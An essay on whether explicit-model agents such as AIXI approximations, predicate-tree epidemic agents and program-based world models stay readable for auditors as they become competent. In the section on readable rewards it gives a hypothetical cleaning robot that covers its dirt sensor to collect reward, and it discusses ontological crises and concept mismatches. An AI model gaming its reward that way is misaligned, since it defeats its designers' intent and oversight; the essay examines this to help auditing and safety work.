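The theorem does not show that more capable agents must be harder to read, because it concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. Its proof relies on a sequence whose generator contains a copy of the predictor and outputs the opposite of what it predicts. Tyres and weather don't contain a copy of the agent predicting them. An adversary might, and the opponents that beat KataGo had trained against it, but an agent can be very useful without being able to predict such an adversary.

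Legg's other results show how unusual the sequences that require a complex predictor are. A simple predictor that looks for repetition can learn a random string of a million bits repeated forever, although the string is far more complex than the predictor. One small fixed predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate while taking fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th bit. By the 300th bit, this limit is about $2\times10^{90}$ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So no physical computer could generate the sequences that require a complex predictor to any great length.

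That small predictor is impractical because it tries every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. Legg notes that similar bounds hold for measures of complexity that include computing time. If a predictor spends a certain time on each bit, the program that contradicts it needs only slightly longer. A predictor that learns everything that programs of up to $n$ bits can generate at about its own speed must therefore be about $n$ bits long. This bound is more relevant to real agents, which can't run for astronomical amounts of time to make up for being short, but it still assumes that the predictor must learn every such sequence, including the contrived one.

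The theorem also sets a minimum complexity for the predictor's program, not for what the program learns. Legg observes that the predictor can watch a sequence for any length of time, so the extra complexity must be information that watching cannot supply. The colour of tyres is not that kind of information, because anyone with a camera can collect it. The code for context tree weighting stays the same length while its trees grow with experience, potentially to 230 million nodes in Pacman, and the theorem sets no minimum size for those trees.

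The algorithm that trains a transformer is simple, but Wyeth answers that people care about how the trained network predicts, not how it predicted during training. The trained network learns from the text it is given, so its weights are part of the learning program and the theorem applies to them. This is correct, but the theorem only gives a minimum size for a given level of power, so we can't use it to work out how much of an actual network's size is necessary for its power. The bandit network had roughly 600,000 weights for a task that the explicit agent performs with four counts and a short rule.

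A simpler argument supports Byrnes better than Legg's theorem does. Suppose a model correctly answers a million yes-or-no questions whose answers are unrelated. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of answers, and the model needs a different internal state for each, so it must hold at least a million bits. This applies to the learned content of every architecture. If a task depends on that many unrelated facts, a competent model has to be long.

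But a long model may still be readable. A numbered list of the million answers would be as long as the argument requires, and anyone could look up answer 48,213. Wikipedia contains far more than a person can keep in mind, but a reader can easily find the article on tyres. Critics of the argument from Legg's theorem have made this reply, and it answers the theorem because complexity measures length, not organisation. Whether a machine that learned the facts for itself would organise them so conveniently is a separate question.

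Legg also concluded, in a result that sounds worse for auditors, that no consistent formal system can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$ once $n$ passes a limit, which he put in the order of 1,000 bits. If such proofs existed for larger $n$, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor with one. The program's length would grow only with the logarithm of $n$, yet it would print a predictor of complexity $n$, which is impossible when $n$ is large. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of text, so Legg expected the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

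The unprovable statement, though, is a claim about universal competence, and none of the four audit questions requires a proof of it. For example, an auditor doesn't need to prove that the tiger agent could learn every sequence of complexity 1,000 to find out why it opened a door.

### Does well-compressed knowledge look like noise?

Wyeth's next reason is that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, because one could use any visible pattern to shorten it further. He thinks of understanding as a kind of compression, so a mind full of deep knowledge would look like random bits from outside, although the right machine could run them.

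Compression can make a record easier or harder to read. Suppose we record whether each of 1,000 cars has black tyres, and 20 of them don't. Storing one bit for each car takes 1,000 bits. Storing the rule "black, except for these" and a ten-bit number for each exception takes 200 bits plus the length of the rule, and the result is easier to read than the full list. There are about $3.4\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 cars out of 1,000, so we could also number all the possible choices and store only the number of the correct one. That number takes 138 bits, but it looks like noise.

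Finding a regularity saved the first 800 bits and made the record clearer. Removing the layout that let a reader pick out a single car saved the last 62. The compressed record is unreadable without the decoder, but a reader who knows the numbering scheme can recover the list with a short program.

Trained networks are far from this limit. The bandit network's memory can be replaced with four counts, which would be impossible if the network were maximally compressed. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross describes work on the internals of networks as compressing explanations of large models. In the Sokoban network, for example, a few rules about paths account for much of what its 59 plan channels do. Understanding the network in this sense means having a shorter description of it. These networks are hard to read partly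 because they contain more than the task requires, which is the reverse of Wyeth's explanation.

*Research Agenda* (2025), a plan for building a readable world model separately from any agent, argues that the shortest description of the world would be easy to follow. People understand a body through its organs, an organ through its tissues and a tissue through its cells, and each step is small enough to hold in mind. The shortest description would be layered in the same way, because it would store once, at a higher level, any information that several parts share.

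The agenda proposes to measure a description's length in a language people know, such as Python. If an unfamiliar language describes the world more compactly, the description must first define that language in Python, as briefly as possible. A neural network would be a long definition because every weight adds to the length. The author therefore expects a chain of simple definitions. An auditor could pick any term, trace its definition back to plain Python, and work forwards again.

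As evidence, the agenda cites the human mind, which can read its own model of the world. A footnote adds that parts of that model may be open only to intuition. For example, most people recognise a friend's face at once but can't write down how. The author also expects some "code-golfing", meaning tricks that save a few characters but make a program harder to follow, much like the last 62 bits in the record of cars. The plan has not yet been carried out, and there are only preliminary ideas for one of its three main problems, how to sort raw data into sets that share the same underlying structure.

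No general method can find the shortest description of a large body of data, so both predictions concern a description that nobody is likely to inspect. Any practical method will stop short of it. In the record of cars, the result's readability depends on whether the method stops at 200 bits or continues to 138.

### Programs that can always run faster

Wyeth's remaining reason is Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Wyeth suspects that intelligent algorithms likewise become very complicated as they approach the limit of what is possible.

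A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* sketched how such a problem works. The task is to simulate the first $N$ programs on a list, running those near the top for far more steps. A faster solver stores the results for the first few programs in a table instead of running them. Some of these programs never stop, but this can't be proved, so a solver without their table entries has to keep running them. The solver can always be made faster by adding more entries.

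Like Legg's theorem, this result relies on a specially constructed hard case, which gives no reason to think that recognising tyres or planning a route has the same property. The faster programs are also not obscure, only longer. An entry such as "program 12 never stops" is clear, but an auditor can't confirm it. That would be a serious problem in an audit, but it concerns trust in the table's source, so a better layout wouldn't solve it.

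### Five parameters or a trillion

The sizes of actual models might settle the matter if neither theorem does. In a comment on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Byrnes objected that Wentworth's title was too strong. Suppose a problem takes $N$ unlabelled parameters with deep learning and $M$ with a probabilistic program. Byrnes finds it plausible that $M$ is smaller than $N$, perhaps much smaller. If $M=5$ and $N=5{,}000$, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret.

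But he added that if $M$ is a trillion and $N$ is a quadrillion, the ratio is the same and people can interpret neither model. At one parameter per second, a person would need five seconds and 83 minutes to read the small models, and about 32,000 and 32 million years to read the large ones. Byrnes expects probabilistic programs to need billions of unlabelled nodes by the time they match human intelligence.

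$M$ may not be smaller, either. Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic programs, which add parameters as the data grow, to need about as many parameters as deep learning does. On this view, a much smaller model is possible only if people already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that there is little more to extract. The bandit is a well-understood case. In the six-symbol example, however, the context tree needs 216 leaves to represent a rule that can be stated in one sentence. To keep an explicit model small, someone has to choose a model class that suits the world.

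In the same discussion, xuan gave three examples of large models that people can read and use. xuan described Unity, a game engine, as a configurable model of the physical world. Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image. GLEAMviz simulates how a disease spreads through human populations. Perhaps no single person fully understands any of them, but xuan considers them far more interpretable than learned networks, and people continue to improve them as their own understanding grows.

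These programs show that a useful model need not be too complex for people to work with, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that has to learn about the world for itself. The programs consist mainly of general rules that people discovered over centuries and wrote down. Users supply many of the particular facts, and Byrnes's tyre problem is about those facts. For example, RenderMan can calculate how a black tyre looks at sunset, but an artist has to specify that the tyre is black.

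Byrnes accepted that readable models can be useful, but claimed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to suffice for artificial general intelligence. For xuan, the difficulty was getting machines to write such models as people do, and in 2022 xuan described the automatic writing of programs as still in its infancy. It is therefore unclear whether machine-written models would have the clear divisions that people put into theirs.

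### Reading one part at a time

No one could read all of a model with a billion parts, so an auditor would have to read selected parts. This works well for a question such as "Why did the model forecast a wet roof?" The auditor starts at the forecast and follows the arrows backwards. If each node depends on three others, going back five steps reaches at most 363 nodes, however large the rest of the model is.

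Some information exists only in combinations of variables. In the proposed tiger experiment, suppose the report reverses whenever exactly one of the lamp and the bell is on, and each is on half the time. An auditor who looks only at the report learns nothing about the tiger's position, and adding just the lamp or just the bell doesn't help. With all three, the auditor can identify the correct door 85% of the time. *Research Agenda* calls such information synergistic, as opposed to unique (carried by only one variable) or redundant (shared by several).

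Checking every combination of parts soon becomes impossible. A model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At five minutes each, the pairs would take nearly five years of continuous work and the triples about 1,600 years. An explicit model can reduce the work, because its arrows show which parts feed directly into the same node. If each node has three inputs, the auditor checks three pairs and one triple per node. That makes 4,000 checks, which would take about two weeks.

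This finds direct interactions but not effects that build up over many steps. A commenter on Wyeth's essay observed that very simple systems can behave in complex and unpredictable ways, so being able to read a system's structure doesn't guarantee that we can understand its behaviour. The Collatz problem is a famous example. It takes any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, the numbers climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1. Nobody has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

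An auditor may not need the general proof. Computers have checked every starting number up to $2^{71}$, which covers any program that starts only from 64-bit numbers. But this required running the rules, because reading them wasn't enough.

Agents have this problem too, since the extended tiger agent's context trees alone were not enough to explain why it stayed in its chair. Questions about what an agent will never do are the hardest to answer, because a single unread combination could be the exception. If we read 100 parts out of a billion and find no harmful rule, we still know almost nothing about the rest.

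Software engineers usually make large programs trustworthy by limiting how the parts can affect one another, because it is much harder to prove anything about a program built without such limits. Similar limits allow some guarantees about an explicit-model agent. In the tiger task, the largest reward is 10 points and the planner looks five steps ahead, so an auditor can tell without reading any of the trees' nodes that the planner will never value a course of action at more than 50 points.

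Another commenter on Wyeth's essay made a similar point about Pascal's mugging, in which an agent gives in to a stranger who offers an absurdly large reward with a tiny probability. A well-understood design with tight bounds can rule this out, but a safe agent must also avoid every other kind of failure. For example, the 50-point limit would not stop the tiger agent from misreading reports when the lamp is on, because its mistaken forecast for the wrong door would be well within the limit.

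## What has happened when explicit model classes were enlarged?

Byrnes and Wyeth predicted that explicit models would become unreadable as they became competent. Since 2010, several researchers have used richer model classes in approximations to AIXI, and others have built world models from programs or hand-written rules. Their results partly test the prediction. The AIXI work includes almost no direct comparisons with neural networks, so it provides more evidence about readability than about relative skill.

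### Questions in place of raw bits

As one remedy for the limits of MC-AIXI-CTW, Veness and colleagues proposed letting its trees branch on predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history. In Pacman, a predicate might be whether the agent has walked down a particular corridor since the game began, which can't be determined from the last 96 bits alone, the most that the original trees could use.

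Good predicates can make a model much smaller. The six-symbol rule that needed a tree of 216 leaves needs only five questions and six leaves when the tree can test predicates such as "the symbol three places back was A".

The fast averaging still works because the CTW recursion requires each node to stop or branch, regardless of what the branch tests. With $D$ predicates, the computation per predicted bit still grows linearly with $D$. However, the predicates have a fixed order, so a tree that uses the tenth must first branch on the previous nine. A badly chosen order therefore brings back the duplicated rules that made Pacman's trees hard to read.

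*Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) also changed CTW's weighting rule to cover a strictly larger class without increasing the order of time or memory required, and it compressed a standard collection of test files better than CTW did. A designer can also average two existing mixtures. Giving each half the weight halves every model's prior, which raises the earlier bound on total squared error by only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

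A Bayesian agent can take on a larger class with little loss of predictive accuracy. The difficulty is finding a class in which the world has a short description. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato note that Bayesian agents scale poorly on tasks with hidden information, and they address this by exploiting the task's structure. With predicates, people supply much of that structure when they write the questions.

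### An epidemic among 1,133 people

In 2022, Yang-Zhao and colleagues built Φ-AIXI-CTW, an agent with predicate trees. Its hardest task was to control a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 links, taken from a dataset of email contacts. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity, so the network has $12^{1133}$ possible states. That is more than $10^{1222}$, compared with about $10^{60}$ in Pacman.

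At each step the agent sees whether each person tested positive, tested negative or was not tested. It can do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine between a fifth and all of the population for one step. It ranks people by how often they lie on the shortest path between two others, because those who often do are likely to spread the disease between groups. The agent loses points for positive tests, vaccinations and quarantines, and gains two points per person for ending the epidemic.

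Using raw bits would be impractical here because one observation takes two bits per person, or 2,266 bits in total. The 96 bits of context in the Pacman agent would cover only 48 people at a single moment. The researchers instead wrote a few functions, such as the share of positive tests in a group, and combined them with different groups, time windows and thresholds to produce 1,489 predicates. A selection program then chose which to keep. The last column shows the range across four experiments.

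| What the predicate tests | Generated | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Observed infection rate in a group | 55 | 3–10 |
| Change in that rate since the last step | 80 | 4–9 |
| How often the agent recently took a given action | 693 | 9–17 |
| Whether its latest actions match a given sequence | 633 | 2–5 |
| Whether its average reward has risen | 8 | 0 |
| Infection rate inferred from a model of the disease | 20 | 0 |
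| Total | 1,489 | 23–34 |

The selection program draws random batches of eight predicates and, for each possible reward, drops those that do not affect whether that reward is likely. It selects a predicate if it was kept in at least 90% of the batches that included it. With 500 batches, a predicate appears in fewer than three on average, so some may have been selected by chance. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the selected action sequences looked random and probably carried little information.

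An auditor can read a list of 34 predicates in a few minutes and learn a good deal from it. For example, the agent has no variable for how many people are actually infected, only for how many have tested positive. The experimenters had offered it 20 estimates of the true infection rate, but the method behind them breaks down when there are so many possible states, and the selection program rejected them all.

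The list also helps explain why the agent kept giving people wasted vaccinations in one experiment. Two doses bring a person to the highest level of immunity, so a third has no benefit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that even the full set of 1,489 predicates did not contain enough information to isolate this dependence on past vaccinations. An auditor could have found the gap before training by checking which predicates record who has already had two doses. An auditor could not do anything comparable with an untrained network, because its inputs may include the whole history without any indication of what it will learn to use.

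Some predicates are hard to interpret on their own. The program divides the infection rate into 32 equal ranges, numbers them in binary and makes a predicate from each of the five digits. The first digit is 1 when the rate is at least 50%, which is easy to understand. The last digit is 1 in every second range, such as 3–6%, 9–13% and 16–19%. This predicate has an exact definition, but it means little to a reader without the other four.

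The learned trees are a bigger obstacle. The agent needs one context tree to predict the next value of each of the 34 predicates, plus more for the reward. Each tree can branch on all 34 predicates and the four bits that encode the action. By the rough formula used for Pacman, the trees for the predicates alone could gain up to $34\times38=1{,}292$ nodes per step, compared with 2,304 in Pacman. The predicates make each branch easier to read, but the trees are still too long to read in full.

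Yang-Zhao and colleagues plotted the agent's actions to describe what it had learned. When vaccines were weak and infections were heavily penalized, it quarantined people almost all the time. With stronger vaccines, it vaccinated at most steps and quarantined occasionally. In another experiment, with weak vaccines and a smaller penalty for infections, the agent received more reward than random play would, but the researchers could find no clear pattern in its actions. The plots could not show the forecasts in the trees that were behind these choices.

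The planner did become easier to inspect. The predicates reduce the history to a relatively small set of states, so the agent can keep its search statistics for its whole life instead of discarding them after each decision. An auditor could look up how the agent values an action in a state it has visited many times.

Choosing the right predicates mattered more than having a short list. With a standard selection method that kept 30 predicates, the agent's performance declined instead of improving. That method had kept none of the predicates for changes in the infection rate. Another list, also short enough to read, did support a competent agent, though that agent was probably not optimal except in one experiment.

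Φ-AIXI-CTW did better than two methods that build decision trees from the same predicates, neither of which improved on the epidemic task. The researchers did not test a neural network, so the results do not show how much, if at all, the readable vocabulary reduced performance.

### Letting a person add words

If an agent's list of predicates is fixed, more data cannot make up for a missing one. For example, the agent won't notice a third vaccination if no predicate distinguishes it from the second. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, to which a person can supply new predicates while it is running. The agent keeps several models, each a full mixture of predicate trees, and weights them by how well they have predicted rewards.

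If a new model's starting weight is too low, the agent will ignore the model for a long time, and if the weight is too high, a bad model can dominate the mixture. DynamicHedgeAIXI gives each new model a starting weight equal to the probability that the whole mixture has assigned to the rewards so far.

Suppose the agent starts with ten equally weighted models and one now holds nearly all the weight. A new model replaces the worst one and starts with a tenth of the leader's weight, or about 9% of the total. If it gives each reward twice the probability that the leader does, it overtakes the leader in four steps. In a simpler version of the agent, the new model starts with the weight of the model it replaces. If that is a millionth of the leader's weight, the same new model needs 20 steps, and one with a smaller advantage needs far more. In the experiments, the simpler version learned more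 slowly, especially in a task where the agent drives a taxi around a small grid.

An auditor can plot these weights over time and see which set of predicates the agent currently relies on. In one epidemic run, the lead passed to a newly arrived model twice between steps 40,000 and 60,000. The leader's weight also drops sharply whenever a new model arrives, but the weighting rule causes this drop, so it is not evidence that the leader has started to predict badly.

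The agent can also consider many more models with only a small increase in its error bound. The bound on its total squared error in estimating future reward grows with the number of times the best model changes, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of models it has ever received. Going from 10 models to 100 only doubles the bound if the number of changes stays the same. An auditor's work grows faster than this logarithm, since each new model has its own predicates and trees to inspect. In the experiments the agent replaced a model every 4,000 steps, which would take less than three days at one step a minute, so an audit of its beliefs could soon be out of date.

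In the experiments, a program rather than a human expert supplied the predicates, drawing them from a list of useful ones and a list of useless ones. At first 5% came from the useful list, and that share rose by five percentage points every 4,000 steps. DynamicHedgeAIXI learned to do well on the taxi and epidemic tasks as the better models arrived, and far outperformed the two decision-tree methods. In rock-paper-scissors, where two predicates are enough, one of those methods was steadier. The experiments show that the agent can use better predicates when they arrive, but they don't test whether people can supply them.

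Yang-Zhao and colleagues consider this a key limitation and write that their approach transfers "a huge burden of learning to the human expert". They suggest that software could generate some of the predicates, or invent new ones. This would relieve the expert but bring back the naming problem, because someone would have to find out what the invented predicates track.

### Atari screens without named objects

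Other researchers in the same line of work used Atari 2600 games to try to do without an expert. The console's screen has 160 × 210 pixels, and each pixel takes seven bits because it can be any of 128 colours. The Pacman agent used one context tree per bit, so the same method would need 235,200 trees for the Atari screen.

*Bayesian Learning of Recursively Factored Environments* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2013) divides the screen into patches and predicts each patch separately. In one version, quad-tree factorisation, the model either predicts a region as a single patch or splits it into four quarters, each of which can be split again in the same way. Up to two rounds of splitting allow 17 ways to divide the screen, and up to three allow 83,522. As with context trees, the model can average over all of these divisions exactly without listing them, so the patches do not have to be chosen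 by hand.

They reported results on predicting the next screens of 20 games, not on playing them, and proved that the average predicts nearly as well as the best division in the class. In *Fast, Scalable Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensional Domains*, Gendron-Bellemare (2013) adds that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels and that the method runs at least as fast as the games.

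A person can look at a predicted screen and see whether the ball has bounced off the wall, which is easier than decoding reward bits in the tiger task. An auditor can also see how finely the model has divided each part of the screen. But a patch is a rectangle of pixels, and when an alien in Space Invaders moves from one patch to the next, nothing in the model identifies it as the same alien. The auditor therefore has to work out how to recognise an alien before checking what the agent believes about aliens.

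Playing well also requires looking many steps ahead, and small errors compound. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step prediction has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, identify this as the main difficulty in scaling up agents that plan with a learned model, and they avoided it by no longer predicting what happens next.

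Their method groups past screens by the action taken and the total reward that followed over a fixed number of steps. For each group it learns a model of what the screens look like. To evaluate an action $a$ on the present screen $s$, it uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each total reward $z$:

$$P(z\mid s,a)=\frac{P(s\mid z,a)\,P(z\mid a)}{\sum_{z'}P(s\mid z',a)\,P(z'\mid a)}.$$

Suppose firing led to a total reward of 10 in 20% of past cases and 0 in the rest, and that screens like the present one are three times as common in the cases with a reward of 10. The probability of a reward of 10 is then $0.6/(0.6+0.8)$, or about 43%, so the expected reward from firing is about 4.3.

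Veness and colleagues tried three quite different models of the screen. None could represent the games perfectly, but the resulting estimates were accurate enough to control play effectively, in a domain far larger than planning agents of this kind had handled before. The agent became more competent partly by giving up the forecast of what would happen next, which an auditor would want to read. An auditor can still find out which past screens preceded high rewards, but not what the agent expects to see after firing, and there is no search tree to examine.

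End-to-end trained policies soon achieved the best results on these games. In 2015, DeepMind reported that its deep Q-network, trained directly from the screen, played about as well as a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. For some years afterwards, agents that planned with learned predictions of the screen could not match networks without such a model. DeepMind's MuZero later used planning and played excellently. Its world model is a neural network whose training does not require the internal states to correspond to screens or objects.

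### World models written as programs

A language model can now do some of the work that Yang-Zhao and colleagues left to the expert. WorldCoder (2024) uses one to write the rules of the environment as a Python program and to revise the program when its predictions don't match what the agent has seen. A planner then uses the program to choose actions. PoE-World (2025) combines many short programs, each covering one regularity, and learns a weight for each. Its tests include the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

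The language model that writes such a program is an end-to-end trained network that nobody can fully read. This is a limited problem because an auditor can examine the program without knowing how the model produced it, just as a person can check a multiplication without knowing how someone else did it. The check still depends on who does it and what they compare the program against.

The agent checks its program by replaying its history and seeing whether the program predicts it. If the program gets 1,000 randomly chosen steps right, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. This bound does not apply to situations unlike those in the history. In the proposed tiger experiment, a program might contain a rule for what happens when the lamp and the bell are both on. If they were never both on during training, the rule is a guess, and replaying the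 history can't show whether it is right.

The auditor can find such guesses with standard software tools that list the lines of a program that a test never ran. The list serves the same purpose as the zero counts in a context tree, but each entry is a rule in a language that programmers already read. In a trained network, almost every weight takes part in almost every calculation, so there is no equivalent list of untested parts.

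Names can still be misleading. A language model might call a variable `ghost_is_chasing` when the code only checks whether a ghost is within five squares. A reader can correct this name from the code alone, as with the tree detector that looked for green pixels, provided the code's inputs have reliable meanings. WorldCoder and PoE-World start from descriptions of objects and their positions rather than raw images. Whatever produces those descriptions is not part of the readable program, and its mistakes enter the program as false facts.

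AXIOM (2025) is a step towards removing that dependence. It is a Bayesian agent that divides the image into objects, groups them into types and learns simple rules for how they move and collide. It adds new parts to its model when the existing ones don't fit. Its designers chose objects as a basic unit, so an auditor can look for a ball, for example, in one place instead of assembling it from patches. They tested it on simple games with a few plain shapes. Objects are far less obvious in photographs or video of a street, so success on the games is little evidence that the same units would work there.

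### Hand-written knowledge outside games

The longest experience with large readable models comes from systems that people wrote by hand. Cyc, which began in 1984, set out to record everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic, and its staff have written millions of them. Anyone who knows the notation can read a single statement and follow the chain of statements behind an answer, but nobody can read them all. Decades of work have not produced the general intelligence that Cyc's founders hoped for or the competence that Byrnes had in mind.

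XCON was narrower and more successful. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used it from about 1980 to check customers' orders and work out how to fit the parts together. It consisted of rules such as "if the order includes this device and no suitable cabinet has space, add a cabinet". It started with fewer than a thousand rules, grew to several thousand within the decade and remained valuable throughout.

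Each rule remained readable on its own because engineers already had agreed names for cabinets, cables and circuit boards, but the collection became difficult to maintain. New products kept forcing the company to revise a large share of the rules, and changing one rule could affect when others applied. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of rules, since five times as many rules means about 25 times as many pairs. The company's engineers eventually had to develop a more disciplined way of writing rules, which made explicit the steps that the old rules had controlled indirectly.

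Outside games, XCON is the clearest case here of a system that was both competent and substantially readable. It is only a partial answer to the doubts about explicit-model agents, because it didn't learn from experience, plan under uncertainty or assign probabilities to rival models. The epidemic agent did all three, but only in a simulator, and there was no neural agent to compare its performance against.

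### Which part gave way first?

For the agents that learn, the model's vocabulary usually proved inadequate before its size became a problem. The epidemic agent's list of predicates was still short enough to read when it was found to lack a way to track past vaccinations. The Atari models had no names for objects, and more experience would not have added any. Even with 34 well-defined predicates, the trees could grow larger than anyone would read.

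XCON's vocabulary remained adequate as the system grew, and its problems came from interactions between rules. The vocabulary probably lasted because Digital's engineers had designed the parts, so they could list every kind in advance and say exactly how it connected to the others, which nobody can do for a street or an epidemic. If so, explicit models should stay readable longest in places such as warehouses, computer networks and factories, where people have already named the parts for their own purposes.

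These cases do not confirm the prediction that agents become unreadable as they become competent. In the epidemic task, the agent with the more informative vocabulary performed better, and that vocabulary was about as easy to read as the less informative one. But in Atari, effective play came only after the designers removed the forecasts. Measuring how much a readable vocabulary reduces performance would require comparing an explicit-model agent with a network trained on the same epidemic, with the same observations and amount of experience.

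## Is it enough to read the design and the goal?

If a competent world model grows too large to read, an auditor might treat it as opaque and read only the planner, the goal and the rule that updates beliefs. In an explicit-model agent, these three parts stay short however much the agent learns. With this fallback, partial transparency, the auditor gives up on answering most of the first audit question (what does the agent believe?) in the hope that the second (what does it pursue?) matters more for safety.

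### The case for partial transparency

Several commenters on a 2025 post by Byrnes defended the idea. One described an agent with a module that turns sense data into beliefs in a known format, a module that chooses actions, and a written utility function that scores the results. People could then prove theorems about the modules and run experiments on them. Another commenter argued that an agent smarter than people will understand things they don't, so its world model has to be partly opaque, but its values can be as simple as its designers like.

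A third commenter said MIRI had a similar plan in its early years. The researchers would write the goal by hand and prove that it survives every change the system makes to itself, so it wouldn't matter if the final system's internals were unreadable. Others in the thread thought the plan had never been realistic.

One reply in the discussion of Wentworth's post said it would be a huge amount of progress to take a trained network apart and find that it runs a known algorithm for Bayesian inference on a big Bayesian network, even though that Bayesian network would still be mostly uninterpretable. Designers who use a Bayesian network from the start don't need to make this discovery. In the Sokoban network, specialists needed several studies to find out how the agent plans.

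In the same reply, the commenter accepted the argument only in part, since Bayesian networks and neural networks are both circuits in which each part depends directly on a limited number of others. The gain comes from knowing the inference procedure that runs on the circuit. Another commenter guessed that if we need 1,000 more units of understanding before we can trust large models with critical decisions, converting a network into a slightly smaller Bayesian network with accurate labels might supply between one and five. Partial transparency would not supply the labels. The second commenter added that the conversion might be worth much more in combination with other methods.

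A written design also limits which computations can happen where. The context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW only count and average, so any comparison between courses of action happens in the planner, and an auditor knows to look there. A neural network can learn to do almost anything in any layer, as Leela's late preference for safe moves showed. The essay *Constraining Minds, Not Goals* goes further and conjectures that all sufficiently general intelligences share architectural features, and that designers could use these to build a powerful system whose structure rules out catastrophic optimisation, provided that people target it carefully.

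A commenter who replied to Byrnes drew the same lesson from software engineering, that it is better to restrict how a program is built than to try to secure it afterwards. Byrnes had pointed out that it is very easy to write a program that will definitely halt, but that nobody can even guess whether some programs found on the internet will. Byrnes's other example was deliberate backdoors, which are trivial to keep out of code you write yourself but hard to rule out in someone else's compiled program.

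The fallback therefore has to be part of the design from the beginning. One commenter observed that earlier theorists had expected advanced AI to have a decision process separate from its world model, much shorter than that model, and increasingly close to a simple ideal. The commenter thought large language models had none of these properties.

### A readable reward can still be the wrong goal

AIXI's goal is perfectly readable, since it is written in the formula as the sum of rewards. But a reward is a number that arrives from outside, and it is usually a stand-in for what the designers want.

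Suppose a cleaning robot receives 1 point for every minute in which its sensor detects no dirt. In an hour, it can earn 30 points by cleaning the room, which takes 30 minutes, or 59 points by covering the sensor, which takes one minute. An agent that knows this and maximises reward covers the sensor. Its beliefs are accurate, its planner works, and the goal is exactly what the designers wrote. An auditor could find the problem beforehand by computing the reward the agent expects from covering the sensor. This works even if the model is opaque, but the auditor has to think of checking that action.

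The designers could try to write a better goal. *Constructability*, an essay on building advanced AI from plain code, describes how researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The robot succeeded, but much less elegantly than one trained on about 900 bits of human feedback. The learned reward captured more of what people wanted, but it was the output of a neural network and so wasn't readable like the written one. The essay uses the backflip as an example of a feature that once seemed to need deep learning, and argues that AI systems can now write explicit code for such features. A goal written this way would be readable, but someone would still have to check whether it was the right one.

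An agent's goal can't be inferred from its behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many goals. Someone who always takes the better-paying lever may want money and choose well, or may want to lose money and choose as badly as possible. For any policy and any reward function, one can describe a planner that would produce that policy from that reward function. A theorem about inferring human preferences shows that a general bias towards simple explanations does not remove this ambiguity. The auditor of an explicit-model agent can avoid it by reading the planner and the reward in the code. The designers still face it when they try to learn what people want by watching them, because they must first make assumptions about how people plan.

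### When the goal refers to a model that changes

A designer could also write the goal as a state of the world, such as a clean floor, rather than in terms of the reward signal. The agent can only evaluate this goal through its model, so the goal must refer to something in the model, and the model changes as the agent learns.

An agent's ontology is the set of things its model contains. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its original goal may not be well defined in the new terms, and it can't plan until it resolves this. Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper.

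For example, suppose an agent manages a lake and its goal gives one point per fish. When the designers wrote the goal, every fish in the lake was a native trout. Carp later arrive, and the agent learns a more accurate model with separate variables for trout and carp but none for fish. If both count as fish, a lake with 300 carp scores three times as much as one with 100 trout. If only trout count, the carp lake scores zero. More data about the lake won't show which reading the designers intended.

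De Blanc considered translating the goal automatically by matching old states to new ones in the way that best preserves their behavior. In the lake, this would probably give points for carp, because carp trigger the same sonar readings that the old model counted as fish. So the translated goal may be wrong even when it is easy to read.

A commenter on Byrnes's post was more hopeful about models with several levels. If an agent tracks how its model of chemistry relates to its everyday concepts, it can recognise a tyre from an accurate description of the tyre's molecules. This helps when only the lower level changes. It would not have helped an agent whose goal was to keep as much caloric as possible in a house, because caloric, the fluid people once thought was heat, is no longer part of physics. The agent could then maximise either temperature or total thermal energy, but these goals differ,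 since a large cold house may contain more thermal energy than a small warm one.

Wentworth describes a version of this difficulty, which he calls the pointers problem, that arises even if the agent's model never changes. People care about things in their own models of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, not about raw sense data. To give an agent such a goal, its designers need a pointer from the human concept to something in the agent's model, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to the concept.

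It may also have a concept that almost matches ours. Suppose its concept of a happy person agrees with ours in 99.9% of possible futures. A planner that examines 25,000 futures will meet about 25 in which the two differ. If any of these gets a higher score than all the correctly judged futures, the planner will choose it. A small error in a concept can have a large effect on behaviour because the planner searches for high scores.

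Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) illustrate the point with a single rule, "not C1, or C2", where C1 and C2 are concepts that a network has learned without labels. Whether the rule is safe depends on what the concepts mean. For example, the rule could decide when a robot may tell someone to touch an oven. It is sensible if C1 means "the oven is hot" and C2 means "the person is wearing gloves". If the meanings are swapped, the rule lets the robot tell someone without gloves to touch a hot oven. Someone who reads the goal therefore still has to check what the learned names refer to, at least for every concept the goal mentions.

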